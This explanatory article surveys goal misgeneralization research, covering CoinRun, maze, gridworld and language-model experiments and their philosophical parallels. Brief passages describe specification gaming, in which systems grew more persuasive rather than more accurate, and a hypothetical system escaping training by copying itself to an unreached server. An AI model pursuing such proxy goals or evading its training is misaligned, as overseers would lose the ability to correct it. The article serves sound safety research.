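# Goal misgeneralization: why training with a correct reward can leave an agent's goal undetermined

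## Why a correct reward can leave the goal open

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a machine learning system trained with correct feedback keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Two papers gave the subject its present form. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced the failure in agents that play simple video games. One agent learned to fetch a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the definition to any learning system and added more examples, including one in a language model.

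In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, and a reward function written by the designers assigns a number to each step. The agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does next from what it observes. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters little by little in whatever direction increases the reward. The designers intend a goal and reward the agent for achieving it, but they never write a goal into the agent. The agent ends up with whatever dispositions the changes to its parameters happened to produce.

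Suppose two parameter settings, θ₁ and θ₂, give policies that score equally well in every training situation but act differently in some situation outside training. The training algorithm compares policies by their scores, so the reward cannot favour θ₁ over θ₂. The reward function would have scored the policies correctly in the missing situation, but it changes the parameters only through the situations in which the algorithm evaluates it. If the θ₁ policy pursues the intended goal and the θ₂ policy pursues a proxy goal (a different goal that earns high reward in training but calls for different behaviour in some other situations), then the correct reward does not determine which of the two goals the agent learns.

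Shah and colleagues make roughly this argument and add that the outcome then depends partly on chance, such as the random initial values of the parameters. It also depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent formal version of this argument. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two utility functions, U and Ũ, when both have the same optimal policies under every distribution of situations available in training. Suppose also that in some other circumstances every optimal policy for Ũ is very bad for U. By the paper's lemma, a training procedure that could return any agent capable in training could then return one that pursues Ũ in those circumstances. In the paper's example, a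 model learns to judge computer code from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to predict what the engineer would say rather than whether the code is correct, and these predictions differ when bugs are too subtle for the engineer to find. The lemma assumes that the training procedure does not favor some equally capable agents over others. Real procedures have inductive biases, so the lemma shows that the wrong goal could result but does not give the probability that it will.

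The goal can stay open even if the intended goal and the proxy goal don't earn exactly the same reward in training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study training that includes a few distinguishing situations, where the two goals call for different actions. If total reward always lies between 0 and 1, failing completely in a fraction α of training situations lowers a policy's average reward by at most α. Real training stops slightly short of the best possible score, say within ε of it. When α is no larger than ε, training can therefore return a policy that pursues the proxy goal throughout. For example, this can happen if 1 per cent of training situations are distinguishing and training stops within 0.02 of the best score.

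Ties are common in practice, at least among models that make predictions. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models did equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data, but performed differently on stress tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. These models were not agents, so the result is evidence about ties and how chance helps break them, but not about goals.

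### A flight-booking assistant

Shah and colleagues also give a toy case, with no neural network in it, that is small enough to check by hand. Alice wants an assistant to book flights for her, and it learns from her past bookings. It assumes that she scores each flight by a weighted sum:

score = c × cost + s × stops + n × night

Here "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 for a day flight. The assistant searches for weights [c, s, n] that reproduce Alice's choices, and its training score is the share of those choices it predicts correctly. Alice's true weights are [−1, −5, −3], so she prefers cheap flights, strongly dislikes stops and dislikes flying at night. The assistant happens to settle on [1, −5, 2].

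The training data are two bookings, each made from a list of three flights. Each flight Alice passed over adds the constraint that the flight she booked must score at least as high. The first constraint is 7c + n ≥ 4c + s + n. The table gives the scores behind all four constraints and the scores for a new list of two non-stop flights.

| List | Flight | Score under intended weights [−1, −5, −3] | Score under learned weights [1, −5, 2] |
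|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | Booked: cost 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Training 1 | Passed over: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Training 1 | Passed over: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Training 2 | Booked: cost 8, non-stop, night | −11 | 10 |
| Training 2 | Passed over: cost 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| Training 2 | Passed over: cost 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |
| New | Cost 4, non-stop, day | −4 | 4 |
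| New | Cost 8, non-stop, night | −11 | 10 |

In both training lists, the flight Alice booked ranks first under either set of weights. All four constraints hold, and the assistant earns full reward with either set. On the new list, Alice would take the cheap day flight, which scores −4 under her weights against −11 for the expensive night flight, but the assistant books the night flight, which scores 10 under its weights against 4 for the day flight.

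Each time, Alice booked the only non-stop flight on the list. Once common terms cancel, the four constraints reduce to three (3c ≥ s, n ≥ c + s, and c + n ≥ s), and the weights [0, −5, 0] satisfy them all. A dislike of stops alone explains all her bookings, so the data don't determine even the signs of the other two weights. One booking from the new list would be a distinguishing situation and would rule out [1, −5, 2], but not [0.5, −5, −3], the weights of someone who enjoys paying more but hates flying at night.

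### Rival hypotheses in science

Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits two or more rival hypotheses and so cannot settle which is true. The classic source is Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher who argued around the turn of the twentieth century that a physicist never tests a hypothesis alone. A prediction follows from the hypothesis together with assumptions about instruments and much else, so when the prediction fails, something in the group is wrong, but the experiment does not show which part. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all knowledge. He held that a person could keep any belief, whatever the evidence, by changing enough other beliefs.

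The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls this holist underdetermination and distinguishes it from contrastive underdetermination, in which the same evidence supports several theories. Duhem recognized the contrastive kind too, noting that refuting the theory that light is a stream of particles would not prove that light is a wave, since it might be something nobody had yet imagined. Alice's assistant is a case of contrastive underdetermination, in which the two bookings are the evidence and the sets of weights are the theories.

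Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its entry *Nelson Goodman*. A thing is "grue" if it is examined before some future time t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The same observations therefore support both the prediction that the first emerald found after t will be green and the prediction that it will be grue, which would make it blue.

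Goals can have the same structure. "Fetch the coin until a certain date, then avoid it" fits any training that ends before the date. Rivals to the intended goal therefore always exist, so their existence alone is not much cause for alarm. The philosopher Larry Laudan made a similar complaint against Quine's followers. He argued that logic allows people to keep a theory whatever the evidence, but that this does not make keeping it reasonable. Something other than fit with the evidence has to decide between the rivals. Goodman's answer was entrenchment, meaning that people project "green" rather than "grue" because they have used "green" in so many past predictions.

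When several goals fit the training reward equally well, a machine learning system's inductive bias determines which one it learns, and that bias need not match human habits. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization requires a proxy goal, but that the existence of one is not enough. They expect the proxies that agents learn to be easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they rest on simpler features or because the agent achieves them more often along the way. This is why an agent could plausibly learn "run to the right" instead of "fetch the coin", but is unlikely to learn the goal with a date in it.

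### Which rivals evidence could separate

Some rival theories make the same predictions about everything. Newton's mechanics gives the same results whether the universe as a whole is at rest or drifts at a constant velocity, so no observation could show which is true. Other rival theories fit the evidence collected so far equally well, but the next experiment might distinguish them. Philosophers call this second kind of underdetermination transient.

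Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar distinction for rewards. They describe two obstacles to inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Representational unidentifiability arises because multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the best actions the same in every environment. They also include in this category the trivial reward that is equal everywhere, which makes all behaviour optimal. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two rewards would produce different behaviour in some environment, but not in those observed.

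Alice's bookings show both kinds of ambiguity. The weights [−2, −10, −6] lead to the same choice as [−1, −5, −3] from any list of flights, and [0, 0, 0] satisfies every constraint because it rates all flights equally. These ambiguities are representational. The ambiguity between [−1, −5, −3] and [1, −5, 2] is experimental, because the two lead to different choices from a well-chosen list.

Amin and Singh argue that changing an agent's environment can resolve experimental unidentifiability. In their example, an agent on a grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a second square, y, is also rewarding and the agent passes through it when doing so adds no steps. Rearranging the walls reveals that y does matter, and another rearrangement reveals that the agent prefers y when x is 11 or more steps away and y is 4 or fewer. An experimenter who could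 rearrange the environment at will and watch an agent that always acted optimally could recover its reward to within an error ε, apart from the choice of units. The number of experiments would grow only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states.

Goal misgeneralization belongs with the experimental kind of underdetermination, which evidence could resolve in principle. A proxy goal does harm only if it calls for a different action from the intended goal in some possible situation, and evidence from that situation could separate the two. More evidence of the same sort may not, however. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that several reward functions can fit equally well even with infinite data. Designers need situations in which the two goals call for different actions, and someone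 has to think of those situations, or come across them by chance, before deployment. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued from the history of science that researchers repeatedly fail to conceive of the theories that later displace their own, although the evidence they already had supported those theories as well. Designers who try to list every proxy goal in advance face much the same difficulty.

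The comparison with science is imperfect because training creates the agent's goal, whereas a scientist studies a world that is already fixed. Emeralds still in the ground are green or blue whatever anyone concludes, but before training there is no fact about what the agent pursues. A designer who adds a situation that distinguishes between possible goals changes which agent training produces, and so can influence the answer as well as look for it. The drawback is that an agent with a proxy goal may keep acting on it until somebody retrains it or switches it off, while a scientist can drop a false theory after one surprising observation.

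### From behaviour to goal

Training may not determine the agent's goal. Separately, the finished agent's behaviour may not determine which goal observers should ascribe to it. Alice's assistant has only the first problem, because anybody can read its three weights. A neural network has no comparable list to read, so observers usually have to infer its goal from its behaviour.

An agent's behaviour depends on how well it plans as well as on what it wants. The assistant that books the expensive night flight may be a competent planner with the weights [1, −5, 2], or it may have the weights [−1, 5, −2] and always pick the option with the lowest score. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that watching such an agent in more environments need not resolve the ambiguity. Preferring simple explanations does not resolve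 it either, since the reversed planner and weights are together about as simple as the original pair. The paper is about inferring human preferences, but the same reasoning applies to any policy. An observer has to assume some degree of competence before ascribing any goal.

An agent's beliefs are also unknown. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that has learned the exact effects of two treatments. The paper constructs two internal models of the world that both fit all the observed data. If another drug sets every patient's blood pressure to the same value, the two treatments have expected utilities of 0.2 and 0.8 under one model, and 0.8 and 0.4 under the other. So even an observer who knows exactly what the AI is trying to maximize cannot tell which treatment it will pick. The paper also shows that in other cases past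 behaviour rules out some actions.

Surprising behaviour also leaves an agent's goal open. An agent that runs past a coin may be indifferent to coins, or it may want the coin and mistakenly expect to find it at the end of the level. This is another case of Duhem's problem, because the behaviour tests assumptions about the agent's goal, beliefs and competence only as a group.

Researchers disagree about how much an agent's behaviour can reveal about its goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) accepts that behavioural experiments can identify a goal in principle, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent maximizes utility optimally and generalizes perfectly to new environments. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It is easier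 to show that a capable agent has stopped pursuing the intended goal than to identify what it pursues instead. Langosco and colleagues therefore consider a plausible proxy goal enough to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, and grant that other goals might explain the same behaviour.

### Specification gaming and capability failure

Specification gaming can look like goal misgeneralization from outside, but in specification gaming the agent scores well on a reward that was itself wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which uses the term "goal misspecification", cites an experiment in which AI systems received feedback on their answers and became more persuasive to the people judging them without getting more of the answers right. The feedback rewarded persuasion, and the remedy is better feedback. In goal misgeneralization, the training record contains no such error. Both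 of Alice's bookings were what she wanted, and the assistant's marks were accurate. Shah and colleagues describe the feedback in such cases as underspecified rather than incorrect, so the remedy has to be something other than correcting it.

In a capability failure, the agent stops acting competently in the new situation. For example, the assistant might start booking flights at random if the airline changed the format of its lists. Langosco and colleagues consider this less dangerous than goal misgeneralization, because an incompetent agent causes only accidents, while a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. In the flight example, an assistant choosing at random between the two new flights would average −7.5 by Alice's true weights, while the assistant with the learned weights always picks the worse flight, which scores −11.

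## CoinRun and the maze agents

Alice's assistant is hypothetical, but Langosco and colleagues produced the same failure in trained neural networks. They used Procgen, a collection of simple video games in which a program generates every level, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few routes. Their agents saw only pixels and normally trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. In each experiment, some feature of the levels stayed the same during training and changed in the test.

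### CoinRun

In CoinRun, the agent's character starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives the only reward, 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the level ended when the agent reached it. This placement came from the original game and was not meant to mislead the agent. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, with the coin at the far right, to test how well agents handle unfamiliar levels. For their test, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random accessible place. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The 100,000 training levels had given it general skills, but the coin was at the end of every level, so training did not separate reaching the coin from reaching the end.

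An agent can pick up a moved coin without seeking it, because the coin often lies in its path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A script that only moved right, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.50 per cent. They think the trained agent's small advantage plausibly came from avoiding monsters and lava. They also show the agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

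Langosco and colleagues allowed for such accidents by using as a baseline how often an agent would run into a coin it could not see. Their trained agent missed the coin less often than this baseline, even when every coin in training had been at the end of the level, so it may have kept a weak tendency to go for coins. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that had a memory. Averaged over ten training runs, their agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible, which suggests that it collected coins only by accident. The two teams also used different measures, so it is unclear whether the agents themselves differed. Langosco and colleagues counted the levels in which the agent missed the coin and reached the end, which leaves out those in which it died on the way, while Shah and colleagues averaged the reward.

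Both teams found ways to prevent the failure. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the training levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. When Shah and colleagues instead spread the coins over the last 20 per cent of the level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere, even in the first 80 per cent, where it had never seen one. In both cases, though, the researchers already knew which proxy goal to rule out.

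Armstrong and colleagues tried to solve the problem without using any reward from the new levels. Their algorithm, a proprietary product of the company Aligned AI, explored levels where the coin had been moved and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for going right. A human overseer then chose once between them. The resulting agent collected the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels, a clear improvement on 59 per cent, but the paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", overstates the result.

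### The permeable wall

The CoinRun agent has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. The two share the network layers that process the image. Training pushes the actor towards moves that turn out better than the critic estimated. Langosco and colleagues tested what each part had learned.

The researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also traced which pixels most affected the estimate, and found that the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin.

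Langosco and colleagues then let the agent walk through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. But the actor went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. If it had the same proxy goal as the critic, it would have stopped just before the wall or come back after overshooting. They conclude that the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, and they call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

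It is therefore misleading to speak of a single goal for this agent. "Get the coin", "get to the wall" and "move right" all called for the same behaviour in training, and the network learned two different unintended goals, with the critic valuing the wall and the actor moving right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the agent as going to the coin's original location, which fits the critic better than the actor. The difference isn't visible in ordinary levels, because a solid wall stops the agent at that spot.

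Only the actor chooses moves after training, so "move right" is the better description of what the agent does. The critic forecasts reward, so its high value at the wall could count as a mistaken belief rather than a goal. But the critic would matter again if training resumed, since its estimates guide the changes to the actor. Langosco and colleagues add that a mismatch between actor and critic could make an agent fail even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation.

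### Cheese, gems and keys

In the maze game, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner, and when they moved the cheese, the agent went to the corner anyway. More varied training helped, but less readily than in CoinRun. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and made this region larger from one agent to the next. Performance in mazes with the cheese anywhere improved as the region grew, but the agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large. These agents had trained on many mazes in which going to the exact corner was not the best way to the cheese, so an agent can keep using a proxy despite some evidence against it in training.

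Another version of the maze offered a choice between two visual features instead of an object and a place. In training, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random position. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem). This is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow things, and the training reward was correct for either purpose. Later experiments have examined why agents favour colour over shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines more generally whether researchers can predict such outcomes from how an agent was trained, using over 100 training pipelines and over 250 new environments.

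The last game is a maze with keys and chests. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited how many chests the agent could open, and an agent that collected every key did well. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

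In this game, the proxy goal is a means to the intended one. Keys are useful as long as there are chests to open, and the agent finds them more often than it receives the reward, which may be why it learned to pursue them. The harm is milder than in the other games, because an agent that hoards keys may still open chests, but later than it should. Langosco and colleagues therefore describe its goal more loosely, as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

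### Agents and devices

In all these games, the researchers watched an agent and judged that it was competently pursuing something. Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal criterion, based on *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). We can describe a system as a device, by specifying its response to each input, or as an agent, by specifying what it optimizes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each description from the system's behaviour alone.

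Let τ be a trajectory, meaning the record of what the system did in one run. For the agent description, take every reward function R on some list, work out how probable τ would be for an agent pursuing R, and average these probabilities, weighted by how plausible each R was beforehand. For the device description, do the same with every fixed rule d that maps inputs to actions. By the paper's definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the test and if, on average over its trajectories,

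Σ_R η_agt(R) · p_agt(τ | R) > Σ_d η_dev(d) · p_dev(τ | d)

Here η is the prior plausibility and p is the probability of the trajectory. In words, pursuing some goal explains the behaviour better than a fixed rule does. The low reward shows that the goal was not the intended one.

Langosco and colleagues checked the criterion on a 20-by-20 grid, where the possible goals were the accessible squares. They generated paths that imitated different kinds of behaviour instead of training policies. The misgeneralizing policy took the shortest path to the place where the goal used to be. The policy with a capability failure had memorized one route and moved at random until it crossed that route. The formula gave the misgeneralizing policy a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, the same as for a policy that always found the real goal, and gave the policy with the capability failure 0.0674.

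The check shows that the formula can separate clear cases, but it was not a hard test. The devices in the comparison could sense only the kind of square directly ahead, so a fixed rule had little chance of explaining a direct path across the grid. The gap could be smaller with a richer set of devices. The authors also acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to choose, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. They add that the split into agents and devices is somewhat restrictive and does not naturally fit systems of several agents. The criterion therefore remains a definition in principle, and the evidence for CoinRun and the mazes is still the agents' observed behavior.

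Shah and colleagues object to a different feature of the definition, which does not require the policy to be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation. If the coin lay somewhere the agent lacked the skill to reach, and the agent competently went elsewhere, Langosco and colleagues' definition would count this as goal misgeneralization, while Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure.

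### How many distinguishing situations are enough?

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, but they tried no smaller share. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested smaller shares in three grid mazes modelled on the earlier games, and proved two theorems about when a proxy goal can survive training.

Theorem 1 concerns standard training, which maximizes average reward over a fixed mix of levels. It covers the case described earlier, in which the share α of distinguishing levels is no larger than training's shortfall ε, and extends it to deployment. Suppose that distinguishing levels make up a share β of deployment levels, and that in each of them a policy can pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still fall more than C short of the best return for the intended goal. Then some policy that passes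 training follows the proxy goal throughout deployment and loses more than βC on average. For example, if 90 per cent of deployment levels are distinguishing and pursuing the proxy loses more than half the maximum return in each, the policy loses more than 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it.

Experiments show that training with a correct reward often leaves an agent's goal undetermined. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy goal, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With standard training, agents misgeneralized until the share reached about 10 per cent in two of the environments, a maze with cheese usually in the corner and a version of keys and chests. In the third environment, where the cheese usually lies on a dish and the proxy goal is to reach the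 dish, 1 per cent was enough to prevent misgeneralization. The failing agents still did well in ordinary levels and still reached the corner or the dish, so incompetence does not explain their low scores.

These thresholds depend on how the agent's input is encoded and how long the agent trains. In the dish environment, the input encodes the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, to make the proxy more prominent. When the researchers encoded the dish once, standard training worked fairly well even with very few distinguishing levels, and extra copies made it much more prone to fail. Theorem 1 suggests that longer training should help, since it should lower ε. With 0.1 per cent distinguishing levels, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing when training continued beyond 200 million steps. At lower shares, extra training brought diminishing returns, even over 1.5 billion steps.

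Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend training on regret instead. A policy's regret in a level is the highest return any policy could get there minus the policy's own return. In minimax regret training, an adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and training adjusts the agent to make this worst-case regret as small as possible. If the agent ignores cheese outside the corner, levels with such cheese produce high regret, so the adversary picks them more often, even if they were rare to begin with.

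Theorem 2 states that a policy within ε of the best possible worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best possible return after deployment. The theorem assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in, so an ideal policy could have zero regret on every level. A policy within ε of that ideal therefore has an average regret of at most ε on any mix of levels the adversary could choose, including the deployment mix. The result does not depend on the share α. The guarantee does not cover levels the adversary cannot choose, and it weakens when the agent cannot observe everything relevant about its level.

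Selecting levels for high regret works better here than selecting them for low reward. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that selected for low reward in the corner maze, it mostly found mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. In most runs, about 80 per cent of the levels it stored were unsolvable, and the agents did not learn to handle even ordinary levels. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, because no policy could do better.

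Real adversaries only approximate the theory. The simpler of the two main methods stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and replays them, and the more advanced one also makes edited copies of them. Both usually raised the share of distinguishing levels well above its original value. In the corner maze, every adversarial method generalized correctly with 1 per cent distinguishing levels, and some needed fewer, while standard training needed 10 per cent. With exact regret values, the more advanced method was robust in all three environments at every share above zero that was tested. If training contained no distinguishing levels, an adversary could help only if its edits could create some, for example by moving the cheese. The designer therefore has to allow the relevant kind of edit, but doesn't have to know that it is the relevant one.

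Regret can rarely be calculated exactly, because that requires knowing the best possible return in each level. The highest return the agent has achieved in the level serves as an estimate instead. In keys and chests, this estimate was so poor that the more advanced adversary did worse than standard training. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom achieves a high return by luck. The estimate of the best possible return is then too low, regret appears low as well, and the adversary passes over the levels the agent needs.

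Even a perfect adversary would depend on the reward being correct in the rare levels it selects. That is a safe assumption in a maze, where rewarding the agent for reaching the cheese is right wherever the cheese is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that in practice reward functions may be wrong in such rare cases, which designers have had little chance to check. An adversary that concentrates training on those cases would then teach the agent the mistake more thoroughly than standard training would.

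## DeepMind's examples, from gridworlds to a chatbot

### Following the wrong guide

Shah and colleagues took their main example from an earlier DeepMind project on imitation, which was not designed to show goal misgeneralization. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues trained an agent to cross hilly 3D worlds and visit coloured spheres in the right order (*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, 2022). The program picks a new order for every episode and does not reveal it. The first sphere the agent enters always earns 1 point, then each correct sphere earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. With five spheres, an agent that guesses an order has a 1 in 12 chance of being right, but it can instead watch an expert bot that has access to the order.

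In training, the bot disappeared at unpredictable times, so the agent learned to remember the route as well as follow the bot. Every rewarded order works equally well in reverse, but in 1,000 trials the agent always completed its circuits in the direction the bot had shown. When there was no bot at all, it could not solve the task.

Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. They report that the agent kept following and did far worse than a random policy. Under the scoring rules above, an agent that follows such a bot into ten spheres, all wrong after the first, scores −8. The agent receives its rewards as an input, so it had the information to notice the problem. An agent with the intended goal would follow the bot at first, lose a point or two, and then start looking for the right order by itself. But the bots in training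 were nearly always right, so the agent had little to gain from learning when to stop following one.

For comparison, the researchers also turned the agent's view upside down, and the agent got stuck. This is a capability failure, and it is less harmful because a stuck agent enters no more spheres and so loses no more points.

"Repeat what you were shown" describes what the agent learned better than "follow the bot" does. Bhoopchand and colleagues found that if the bot shows a wrong route and then disappears, the agent keeps repeating that route alone. They did not establish whether the agent remembers the places or the order of the spheres, which they could have tested by moving the spheres when the bot left. The later journal version, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), calls the behaviour "objective misgeneralisation" and suggests training with a variety of experts,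 including noisy ones and ones with different objectives.

The project aimed to produce an agent that learns reliably from others, and by that standard this agent succeeded. It misgeneralized only relative to the goal it was rewarded for, visiting the spheres in the right order.

### What counts as pursuing a goal

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization using two terms. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if tuning it to do the task well there would be quick compared with training a model from scratch. Writing a better prompt or adding a little training counts as tuning. The model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with another goal and not with the intended one.

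This definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything. It does not distinguish an agent that is indifferent to the order of the spheres from one that wrongly trusts its partner, because the two behave the same way. It also applies outside reinforcement learning, unlike Langosco and colleagues' criterion.

Almost any behaviour does some task well, which is one difficulty with the definition. The agent with the upside-down view, for example, does well at the task of staying where it is. Only the definition's other condition, that the model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, can exclude this case. Whether the agent is capable depends on how quickly it could adapt to a flipped view, and "quickly" has no exact threshold. Clear cases such as the anti-expert don't depend on this threshold, because the agent there still moves around skilfully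 and enters one sphere after another.

### Shields and trees

The sphere agent failed because the researchers gave it a bad partner, but in the *monster gridworld*, a simple game played on a board of squares, the agent brings about the harmful change itself. It earns 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 each time a monster attacks it. If it is carrying a shield, it loses no points, and the attack destroys both the shield and the monster. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain, then concentrate on apples.

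Shah and colleagues trained the agent in episodes of 25 steps and tested it in episodes of 200. Monsters were almost always present in the short episodes, so shields stayed useful. In the long ones, the agent eventually destroyed all the monsters but kept picking up large numbers of now worthless shields. A second agent, trained in episodes of 100 steps, switched almost entirely to apples once the monsters were gone. Only the episode length changed between training and testing, but by destroying the monsters, the first agent put itself in a situation it had hardly seen in training. Like the keys in Langosco and colleagues' maze, the shields were a means to an end, and the agent kept collecting them after they had stopped serving that end.

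DeepMind's researchers knew from the start which failure they wanted from this example and had to adjust the game until it appeared, according to their follow-up post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*. At one stage the agent learned to run away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster. The example shows that an agent can cause its own distribution shift, but it is poor evidence about how often this happens.

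In the *tree gridworld*, the agent never stops learning, so there is no separate test. It earns reward by chopping down trees, and new trees grow faster when more are standing, so the best policy is to chop less when trees are scarce. At first the agent is bad at chopping, and the forest stays full. As it improves, it chops faster and faster until no trees are left. It then gets almost no reward for a long time before it learns to hold back.

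Just before the forest disappeared, all of the agent's experience fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Shah and colleagues treat everything before any such moment as training and everything after it as the test. On this view, continual learning does not prevent goal misgeneralization, although it may correct the proxy goal after the damage is done. In the experiment, the trees eventually grew back. The follow-up post points out that if the trees could not return from extinction, the agent would never recover. It adds that a more capable system might end the learning process, for example by running a copy of itself on a server that training does not reach.

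The tree case is the same kind of failure as CoinRun, even though it can also be called an ordinary beginner's mistake. The agent in the tree case had never experienced scarcity, and the CoinRun agent had never seen a coin in the middle of a level. Both agents had the necessary skills, but their experience had not yet given them a reason to use those skills as the designers wanted.

### Two early language models

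The other examples come from older language models. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, a prompt containing ten worked examples, without training it further. In each, a user asks for the value of an expression such as x + y − 3, and the computer asks for the values of the two variables before giving the answer. The model has to work out the task from these examples, which is known as few-shot learning.

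Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) report in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that Gopher did well on new expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, it still asked at least one question before answering, such as "What's 6?", even though it needed no more information. Every example in the prompt had two unknowns, so the examples fitted both the goal of asking for needed information before answering and the goal of always asking something first. The harm is trivial, but the case shows that goal misgeneralization can occur without reinforcement learning or any change to a model's parameters.

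The idea for this example was that a model might come to value gathering information for its own sake, and according to the follow-up post it worked immediately. Other ideas did not. In one of them, the team suspected that a model used to summarizing news might learn to include real-world facts, and would then invent some when summarizing essays that contained none. According to the post, the model did sometimes invent facts, but its behaviour looked more like general weirdness than competent pursuit of the wrong goal, so the team left the example out.

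InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from early 2022 and a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a less certain example of goal misgeneralization. OpenAI wanted it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, and trained it on the judgments of human raters who compared its answers. It still gave detailed answers to harmful questions, including advice on how to rob a grocery store. It seems to have learned to be informative even when the information does harm. Shah and colleagues call it only a possible example because the raters' feedback may not have been correct.

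OpenAI's paper on the model, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), explains that the company told raters to prioritize helpfulness during training, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. If raters would have scored the advice on robbery highly, the model did what the feedback rewarded, and the case is closer to specification gaming. Shah and colleagues asked the OpenAI researchers, who guessed that some raters would have given such answers high scores and others low ones.

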